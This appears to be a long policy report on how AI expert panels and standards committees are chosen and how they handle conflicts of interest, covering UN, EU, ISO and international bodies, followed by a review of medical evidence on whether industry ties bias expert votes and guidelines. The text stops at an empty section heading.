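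The Regulation requires at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries should have at least one member if a suitable person applies, and none may have more than three. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one whose gender is underrepresented.

The European Commission's published list of 60 members includes nationals of all 27 member states and one person each from Iceland and Norway. These countries account for 49 members, one more than the minimum of 48, and seven countries have reached the limit of three members each. The other 11 members come from countries such as Canada, the United States and China. Most of the 60 work in universities, and the rest are at public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. The Regulation calls for a range of expertise,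 including fundamental rights and particular industries, but doesn't reserve seats for any discipline.

No member of the EU's panel may be employed by an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their term. This is the clearest difference from the UN panel, whose four members at US technology firms would have to leave their jobs before joining the EU's. The rule covers far more than the best-known AI companies, because a start-up that sells software for reading X-rays is also a provider. Read literally, it could even exclude a professor whose university releases its own language model, though the wording about independence may give the Commission some discretion.

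The rule has other limits. It applies only to the term of office, so it doesn't exclude Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. It doesn't mention shares, which an expert would have to declare but not necessarily sell. It covers the expert's own contracts, but the Regulation doesn't specify whether this includes contracts held by an employer, such as Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn runs and which tests models for AI developers. The US statute that covers FDA advisers does treat an employer's financial interests as the adviser's own.

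Each expert must declare any interest that may compromise their independence, impartiality or objectivity, or that someone could reasonably think might do so, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Regulation doesn't set a minimum sum or say how many years back to go, and leaves the questions to a standard form. Experts submit the form with their application, then update it before their appointment and whenever their circumstances change.

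Article 68, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires members' declarations of interests to be public, and the Regulation adds their CVs. The Commission offers a single file with the biographies and declarations of all 60 members. A journalist can use it to check whether a member has reported consulting for an AI company, but members write their own declarations and may leave things out.

Most conflicts of interest are managed when the Commission assigns tasks. A secretariat, which the AI Office provides jointly with the Commission's research centre, must identify and manage potential conflicts. For each task, the Commission can appoint a lead member (the rapporteur) and two contributors after consulting the chair. It takes possible conflicts into account, so an expert with a tie to a company can stay on the panel without working on that company's models. If the Commission also hires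 a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether this could compromise a task the member already has and, if so, reassign that task.

Votes of the whole panel are harder to protect this way. The Regulation's articles on independence don't mention recusal, so whether someone with a tie to a company may vote on an alert about it depends on the panel's rules of procedure. Those rules must be public, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt them. The AI Office can, but doesn't have to, dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or declarations.

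Unlike WHO, the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests. Payment makes it easier for people without a company salary to do substantial work. Members can also start work on an alert without being asked, but the Regulation provides no fee for that, so they have a financial incentive to work on the office's priorities rather than their own.

Companies can still give their views through a separate Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day with members from industry, civil society and universities. This resembles the arrangement the Oxford group had wanted for the UN. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that companies have put so much money into universities and think tanks that the Commission can't manage the panel's conflicts at all.

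### The chairs of the EU's code of practice

The chairs of the code of practice had a more direct influence on companies' obligations than either scientific panel, but the law has far fewer rules for them. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The office may invite companies to take part, and civil society, industry and academics may support the work. The article doesn't mention chairs, so it sets no criteria for choosing them, requires no public declaration of interests and has no procedure for conflicts.

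In September 2024, after a call for applications, the EU's AI Office named 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess the risks of the most capable models, how to reduce them and how companies should govern them. The office said it had considered expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. Several of the 13 worked outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford University.

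Members of the European Parliament questioned the Commission about the appointments, which mattered because the chairs had considerable influence over the text. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part, too many to write the text together. The chairs and vice-chairs collected comments, met the model developers in separate workshops and wrote successive drafts until the final version of July 2025. When participants disagreed, the chairs decided what went into the next draft.

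A chair's interests could therefore shape the text in ways that are hard to spot later. For example, the code's safety chapter asks companies to have outside evaluators test some of their models. A chair who works for an evaluator, or hopes to found one, would gain from a broad version of that requirement, and a chair who consults for a developer would gain from a narrow one. Either interest would probably disqualify someone from chairing a NICE committee that writes a single guideline, under NICE's rules.

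Four of the 13 (Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) now also sit on the EU's Scientific Panel, where they advise on enforcement. The AI Act requires them to make public declarations as panel members, but it did not require any when they were writing the code.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. Governments agreed to commission it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. No treaty or statute governs it. The British government chose Bengio as chair and published principles and procedures for the work.

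The chair has unusually wide powers over membership and selects the writers, most of whom are academics and researchers at non-profit organisations. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a representative to an Expert Advisory Panel. These representatives comment on drafts, but the independent experts writing the report have full discretion over its content. The first full report, published in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, and the second, published in February 2026, had more than 100.

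This arrangement gives governments less control than they have at the IPCC, but it also makes the report depend heavily on one appointment. The UN's panel elected its own co-chairs, and the EU's panel recommends a chair whom the Commission then appoints. For this report, Britain alone picked the person who picked the writers. Britain also provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, so the institute has its own stake in how seriously governments take AI risks.

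Bengio has warned publicly about advanced AI for several years, and he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs. NICE would be unlikely to let someone with such well-known opinions chair a guideline committee, and WHO would prefer a methodologist. But the AI report doesn't recommend policies, and a little-known methodologist might have struggled to recruit a hundred prominent researchers or get 30 governments to listen.

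The report lists its contributors with their affiliations. An affiliation can show that a contributor works for a university, but not whether they also advise a start-up, hold shares in a chip maker or run a laboratory on a company grant.

### How the four compare with the IPCC

The IPCC is a useful comparison because it has had to defend its independence for much longer than any AI panel. Its conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2024) covers its leadership and the authors responsible for report content. The policy aims to avoid situations in which a reasonable person might dismiss the panel's work simply because a conflict exists. Under the policy, reporting a potential conflict doesn't automatically mean having one, which may make people readier to mention doubtful cases. According to Tucker and colleagues, individual disclosures are confidential and a standing committee reviews them.

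| Body | Who chooses the members | Required balance | Declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | The Secretary-General recommends a list and the General Assembly appoints it | Regions, gender and disciplines; at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Members must disclose all conflicts; the UN's page on the members doesn't include them |
| EU Scientific Panel | The Commission, from applicants | At least 80% from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway; at most three per country from that group; gender balance where possible | Public by law |
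| Chairs of the EU code | The AI Office, from applicants | None in the AI Act; the office considered geography and gender | None required by the AI Act |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, who selects the writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | One adviser per participating country or organisation | The report gives contributors' affiliations |
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; the elected Bureau selects them | Regions, gender, experience and scientific views | Confidential; a standing committee reviews them |

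People may be franker on a form that only a committee will read, and the committee can ask follow-up questions that a newspaper reader can't. But confidential review protects the panel's work only if someone reviews the forms and can act on them. The IPCC has a committee for this, and the EU's panel has a secretariat with a legal duty to manage conflicts. The UN resolution requires disclosure but doesn't make anyone responsible for reviewing the forms or acting on them.

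Because of these differences, a panel member's interests may be public only because they also serve on another body. The Commission publishes a declaration for Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, because he also belongs to the EU's panel. Most of his UN colleagues have no such published declaration.

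## Who sits on the committees that write technical standards for AI?

Outsiders can't look up who belongs to the committee that writes the EU's technical standards for AI, or who pays its members, although the EU publishes a declaration of interests for every member of its Scientific Panel. The committee has to turn the AI Act's broad duties, such as reducing risks to an "acceptable" level, into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. It will therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice.

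### From a request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. Three private organisations can write these standards: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical products) and ETSI (for telecommunications). A standard counts as harmonised only if one of them adopts it at the European Commission's request.

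The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and replaced it in 2025. The standards cover the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, transparency and human oversight. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the EU reportedly left ETSI out because it thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

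CEN and CENELEC write the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021. Its working groups write a draft, which national standards bodies open to public comment and later vote on in its final form. If the text passes, the European Commission checks it against the AI Act and the original request, and can then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance starts only with that citation. Governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. In February 2026, the Commission told a European Ombudsman inquiry that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

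Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers of the drafting. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they can't vote and don't draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard satisfies the law. For example, several different limits on a hiring system's error rate might satisfy the law, and the committee can choose among them.

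The Commission used the consultancy EY to assess drafts of earlier standards. EY has staff on JTC 21 and works for companies in the industry. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that EY would not assess the AI standards. Commission officials will assess them instead.

### How an expert gets a seat

Experts join JTC 21 through national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, because these bodies are the members of CEN and CENELEC. A company typically pays its national body's membership fee and takes part in the body's "mirror committee", which agrees the country's position on JTC 21's work. The company can then ask for an employee to join the national delegation.

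Experts on a committee have two roles. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on drafts, and their heads must present the position agreed in their country. In the working groups, which write the drafts, experts speak for themselves and their employers. An engineer at a software company can therefore argue for her employer's wording in a working group and later present her country's position on the same draft.

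A standard's content depends heavily on who supplies the first text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can offer it as a starting point, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write anything.

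The number of people writing the standards may have shrunk further in October 2025. Because the work was late, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that the leaders of several AI standards objected to handing the work to handpicked experts. Choosing active experts saves time, but it also favours those whose employers can pay them to attend.

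### Why the names stay private

CEN and CENELEC keep a list of JTC 21's members on an online platform that only participants and some Commission officials can open. The list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that data protection and copyright prevent wider release of the list and the minutes, and that anyone can register with a national body and ask to take part. A journalist who joined this way would have to accept the rules on what participants may repeat.

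Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as committing participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The fuller wording given by the European Commission applies only when people use information that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows them to name others who consent. This resembles the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not identify the speaker. Somebody at a non-profit still told Corporate Europe Observatory that they couldn't discuss who was on the committee. They may have been right to be careful, because a separate rule keeps working documents within the organisations involved.

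Money is another reason for secrecy. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell the finished standards, and the European Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the organisations' commercial interests. That argument is reasonable for draft text but much weaker for a list of names and employers, which nobody could use in place of the standard.

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory formally asked the Commission, which will approve the standards, for the experts' affiliations. The department responsible replied in August that it had no documents showing them. Several of its officials can open the membership list, but it doesn't include employers.

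### Two counts of one committee

Without a public list, people have had to estimate JTC 21's make-up, and the two available counts seem to contradict each other.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire cited by the European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other online material | Survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness |
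| People covered | 143, when JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts | Not stated |
| Response rate | Not applicable | Not stated |
| Main result | 55% from companies or consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |
| Consultants | Counted with companies | Not stated |

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 apparent members of JTC 21. It linked 54 to companies, 24 to consultancies, 23 to universities or think tanks, and 13 to civil society. It relied on what people wrote about themselves or each other and couldn't confirm every membership. Some groups may be more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think so. A consultant can win business by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little from doing so.

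The missing members could change the result a great deal. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, the search missed 57 of them. The industry share would fall from 55% to 39% if none of the 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and rise to 68% if all of them did.

The questionnaire is harder to assess because the European Commission gives neither the number of respondents nor the percentages for each group, and the results are on the closed platform. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group that ran the survey, and members who care about inclusiveness may have been more willing to reply. If 80 of 200 members had answered and 45 of them came from outside industry, the Commission could truthfully report "more than half", even though those 45 would be less than a quarter of the committee.

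How consultants are classified could explain the whole disagreement. "Independents" might include self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted with industry. Moving seven of its 24 consultants into another category would leave companies and consultancies with 71 of the 143 people, slightly under half. Staff of large firms such as Deloitte probably wouldn't call themselves independent, but seven people working alone or in tiny firms might.

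In January 2025, before the questionnaire, the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority, though it had no official figures. The two counts may differ because the membership changed afterwards, but it seems at least as likely that members were counted differently. Both counts are compatible with an industry share of around half, and neither is good enough to show whether the share is above or below that.

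The evidence on national committees is firmer, because some national bodies publish lists of committee members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French and British AI committees and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. Civil society had 4% of the French places and two of the 89 British ones. These committees decide how their countries vote, so their make-up may matter more than JTC 21's.

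### One employer in several delegations

A company with offices in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees each of Microsoft, IBM and Huawei on JTC 21. Under the UN panel's limit of two members per affiliation, each company would have had to withdraw two of its four. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's.

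An anonymous expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and express very similar opinions. It looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had also seen an expert defend a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company.

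These recollections come from people who wanted stricter rules, and they don't show how often this happens or whether it has changed a standard. Colleagues may also agree because they share technical experience. But in a system that works by consensus, the chair needs to know whether seven similar opinions come from seven organisations or one, and participants at meetings hear only a speaker's name and country.

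More than half of the corporate members Corporate Europe Observatory found worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter worked for American ones, so large US companies don't seem to dominate by numbers alone. The group's case against the biggest firms depends more on their staff time, experience and presence in several countries. Most of the European companies seemed to have only one representative.

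Consultants make it harder still to tell whose view a speaker is expressing. They don't have to declare publicly who pays them to take part, and even colleagues in the same JTC 21 working group may not know. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office, though it documented no specific contract. Deloitte and EY each had several people on JTC 21, and their clients could include both AI developers and the companies that buy from them. A medical panel using NICE's rules would require a consultant to declare such a client if the guideline affected that client.

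Companies also host or sponsor the committee's meetings. The committee held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the November plenary in Turin. When asked whether the Dublin venue created a conflict of interest, the European Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that a university had hosted the next plenary, in Bath. Providing a free meeting room matters much less than being able to send four experts.

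### What keeps civil society out

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, which standards bodies have often neglected. These organisations can comment and join the drafting, but they cannot vote.

The EU helps pay for consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups to work on standards. On average, the European Commission gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental body ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million through a different kind of grant. These sums have to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery, not only AI.

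Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, but lack of time and experience also makes it hard to take part. One person at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents, while some of the other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation said that gathering everyone's feedback while attending the meetings was a full-time job.

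Still, these groups have more influence than you would expect from their numbers. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The children's rights group 5Rights and other organisations also take part. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. They can do this by arguing well in a working group, but lose that advantage when the national bodies vote.

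The public can follow some of the work. JTC 21 has a website, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers developments in the European and international committees. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Commission. It makes the process easier to understand, but readers still can't find out which companies' employees wrote a particular clause.

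### The international committee and the United States

Some of JTC 21's text comes from SC 42, the AI committee of the global standards organisations ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC give priority to international standards that meet European legal and market needs. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC documents. Corporate Europe Observatory found that company employees edited six of seven such documents with a named editor.

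Little is publicly known about SC 42's membership as a whole. At the start of 2025, its chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. People who had attended both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 was much less diverse than JTC 21. The most recent ISO figures the group could find came from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. The four organisations with a guaranteed place in European standardisation have no automatic place at ISO or IEC.

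ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation should manage its work on AI. A Microsoft employee edited it for SC 42 and also edited the corresponding item in the European committee, JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US companies pushed for the EU to adopt the standard. But it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

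The argument delayed JTC 21's work on quality management by more than a year, and the European Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable for meeting the Act's requirements in that area. ISO and IEC expect their standards to use this definition of risk, so the companies on SC 42 may not have introduced it. But the same expert said nobody on SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 considered it as part of a law. A committee with more specialists in fundamental rights might have noticed the problem earlier.

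The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, represents the United States at ISO. The government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sends experts to standards committees and publishes its own guidance. Its 2023 framework for managing AI risks is voluntary, and no federal law gives it the effect of a harmonised standard. In February 2024, NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help with its work on AI safety, and published their names. Publishing these names goes further than JTC 21 does, but it doesn't reveal what individual experts own or which clients they advise.

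### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, require consultants to declare their interests and clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of members. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025 that September.

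The complaint rested on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their preparation in detail. In 2024, it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same principles of openness should apply while the standards are being written.

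The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling doesn't extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how AI systems work, and that companies will be the standards' main users. The Commission noted that its own expert groups require members to declare they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would shut out every company that provides AI systems.

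This is a good argument against excluding industry, but Corporate Europe Observatory's specific demands were mostly about disclosure. A Microsoft engineer could keep her seat if the public knew where she worked, and so could a consultant who named his clients. The Commission's only comment on publishing the membership was that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and it didn't explain how listing members' employers would reduce sales.

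In a letter dated 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors JTC 21 but said important issues remained. The court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations.

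The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures this important to EU law should be transparent. She made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use its means to press the standards organisations for more openness. The headline of her press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised this request rather than the finding in the Commission's favour.

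The Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission, and the Commission doesn't run CEN or CENELEC. A change in the law could go further, and the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standards since 2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposals would speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness (*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The European Parliament and national governments could amend the proposal to require that each expert's employer and clients be published.

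## Do experts with industry ties make more favourable recommendations?

Campaigners want to know who employs the people writing AI standards because they expect those employers to influence the text. Medical researchers have been testing a similar expectation since at least 1998 by comparing the recommendations of experts who have company ties with those of experts without them. Experts with ties tend to be somewhat more favourable to companies' products, but researchers have found it much harder to show that the ties are the reason.

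### Twenty-one studies of medical recommendations

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined 21 studies of recommendations about drugs and medical devices. The studies covered 106 clinical guidelines, 1,809 advisory committee reports, 340 opinion pieces such as editorials, and 497 narrative reviews, which summarise research without searching for it systematically. Bero had co-written one of the 21 studies, so she took no part in selecting or assessing them.

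The reviewers mostly kept the original researchers' definitions. A financial conflict could be company funding for the document or an author's ties to a company. A committee counted as conflicted if even one member had a financial tie. "Favourable" meant, for example, recommending a drug or voting to approve it. Where researchers had graded recommendations on a scale, the reviewers counted positive grades as favourable and grouped neutral grades with negative ones.

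The results are given as relative risks, meaning how many times as often documents with financial conflicts were favourable as documents without them. A value of 1 means no difference. For all four types together, the relative risk was 1.26. If 50 of every 100 documents without conflicts are favourable, 63 of every 100 with conflicts would be. Even if the conflicts caused the whole difference, 50 of those 63 would have been favourable anyway. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.09 to 1.44, or about 55 to 72 favourable documents in 100.

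| Type of document | Studies combined | Documents | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 4 | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 4 | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | 13 | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

The relative risk is above 1 for all four types of document, but every interval includes 1, so none of the results rules out no difference. For guidelines, the figure of 63 in 100 could be as low as 46 or as high as 85. The main problem is that each estimate comes from only four studies. The studies of opinion pieces also disagreed a good deal. Ties may well matter more in an editorial, whose author can pick which evidence to mention, than in a guideline that follows set methods. But the interval for opinion pieces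 is so wide that their higher figure could be due to chance.

The combined estimate is more precise because it uses all the data. However, the reviewers hadn't planned that analysis, and it treats an editorial and a committee vote as comparable. The results for all four types of document point in the same direction, which is probably better evidence than the figure of 1.26.

Experts have drawn different conclusions from these numbers. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites the interval for guidelines and calls the influence of conflicts uncertain. The Cochrane version of the review, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, suggests that doctors and patients should rely mainly on documents whose authors have no financial conflicts. These positions are compatible, because a doctor with two equally good guidelines loses little by choosing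 the one without conflicts.

The review is less useful for designing a panel. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between documents where at least half the authors had ties and those where fewer did, but they had little data on this. None of the studies let them compare chairs with ordinary members. The medical rulebooks limit conflicted members to a minority and set the strictest rules for the chair, which seems sensible, but the review doesn't show whether either rule reduces bias. Its only evidence on non-financial interests is one small study of radiologists on screening panels.

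### Why the ties may not be the cause

Documents with and without industry ties can differ in other ways that affect their recommendations, which is called confounding. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of the 21 studies had dealt with it inadequately, often because they compared documents about different drugs or different patients. A promising new cancer drug may attract more research money and more praise than an old one. Experts who write about it would then have more ties and be more favourable, even if no payment had influenced them.

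Companies also choose which experts to pay. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists already like a drug, and its maker hires ten of those 60 as speakers. All ten speakers would recommend the drug, compared with 50 of the other 90 specialists, or 56%. The relative risk would be 1.8, even though the fees changed no one's opinion.

Knowledge could have a similar effect. A company testing a heart drug wants cardiologists who understand it, and those cardiologists may recommend the drug because they know when it works. They may also overrate a treatment they have spent years studying. The review measured how often recommendations were favourable, not how often they were right, so it can't separate good judgement from bias.

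The choice of remedy depends on which of these explanations applies. If a payment changes an expert's mind, ending the relationship early enough might prevent the bias. But if the company picked someone who already agreed with it, making them give up the fees would not change their opinion. A panel of such people would still lean towards the company, so the organisers would need to appoint others who disagree.

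Some evidence suggests that payments or hospitality change behaviour. *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (The New York Times, 2014) describes research on doctors who attended two symposia with all expenses paid. Of those interviewed, 85% said that such invitations wouldn't influence their prescribing, but their prescriptions for the promoted drugs nearly tripled afterwards, a much larger rise than the national increase. This is stronger evidence of cause than a single comparison between people with and without ties, because the research followed the same doctors over time. However, the doctors also heard presentations about the drugs, which could explain some of the increase, and the research measured prescribing rather than votes on a panel.

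Missing information about conflicts can hide an effect as well as create one. Eleven of the 21 studies relied only on conflicts disclosed in the documents. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, an earlier review found undisclosed financial conflicts among 32% of guideline authors. If researchers count such people as having no ties, the difference between the two groups looks smaller than it is.

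### How FDA committee members vote

Votes on FDA advisory committees allow a fairer comparison, because members with and without ties consider the same drug at the same meeting. Nejstgaard and colleagues combined three studies covering 17,816 individual votes. Members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to favour approval, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.21. If 50 of 100 members without conflicts voted for a drug, about 57 of 100 with conflicts would.

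Interest in these votes grew after a 2005 meeting about three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) recounts that members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

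Lurie and colleagues examined transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 to see whether this was typical. They worked with Public Citizen, a consumer group that had earlier threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers. Seventy-six of the meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. They compared members with and without conflicts within each meeting and combined the results, leaving out unanimous votes because those can't reveal a difference.

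Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one (interval 1.03 to 1.17). The ratio was 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) for members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker. It was 0.74 for members with ties to the maker itself, but that estimate comes from only 11 usable meetings and is imprecise (0.39 to 1.39).

The result for competitors is odd, because a member who wanted to protect a competitor's profits should have voted against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any industry tie may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry. The FDA may also have already screened out the people with the most serious ties to sponsors, or 11 meetings may have been too few to detect an effect.

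*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. Her results are odds ratios, which compare two groups' odds of a favourable vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no).

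| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote favouring the sponsor, compared with no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. The odds ratio of 4.97 compares odds rather than probabilities, so it doesn't mean that advisory board members were five times as likely to vote yes. The New York Times reported the probabilities of a yes vote: 52% for committee members overall, 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for those who served on the sponsor's advisory board and no competitor's. Measured as a probability, having a tie only to the sponsor makes about the same difference as the review found for committee reports.

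Milbank's press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, reports that members who owned part of the sponsor or spoke for it were also more likely to vote in its favour, if they had no such tie to a competitor. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members without ties.

Perhaps payments from several companies give an expert no reason to prefer any of them. Or perhaps several companies hire the same expert for her knowledge, whereas one company's advisory board attracts people who believe in its product. The contrast may also be weaker than it looks, because the odds ratios compare each group with members who have no ties. They don't by themselves show that members with one tie vote differently from members with several.

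Even the direction of the association depends on how researchers define a conflict. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive relationship between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow measure. With a broader measure, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. The paper found stronger evidence that other characteristics, such as expertise, affected members' votes. Expertise, rather than conflicts, could therefore plausibly explain some of the differences in the other studies.

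All these studies cover only members whom the FDA had allowed to vote. When Lurie and colleagues did their research, FDA procedures automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, and we can't infer from the results how the excluded experts would have voted. One study in the review used only meetings from 2008 onwards, after the FDA had tightened its rules, and found a weaker association than the others. The stricter rules may explain this, but the drugs and committees had also changed.

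### Would removing conflicted voters change the outcome?

A small bias matters most when a vote is close. Lurie and colleagues recalculated each vote without the members who had any conflict. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at eight and did not change at four. The median change among the 31 was three votes. But the overall result did not switch between favourable and unfavourable at any meeting.

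The count of 31 to 8 is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because part of it is arithmetic. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, excluding their votes cuts the margin from 12 to 9, even though they voted like everybody else. Up to half of the votes in this analysis were unanimously in favour.

*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported on later research that also found little practical effect on outcomes. The COX-2 meeting is an exception. It took place after the period Lurie and colleagues studied, and they would have excluded it anyway because the FDA didn't classify it as a meeting about a specific product.

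Recounting the votes without conflicted members also can't remove their influence on how others voted. If a respected cardiologist with a conflict persuades four colleagues, deleting her vote doesn't change theirs. Lurie and colleagues tested for such group effects by checking whether committees with a higher proportion of conflicted members were more favourable, and found no relationship. But they had only 76 meetings, about very different drugs, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

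### Studies published since 2021

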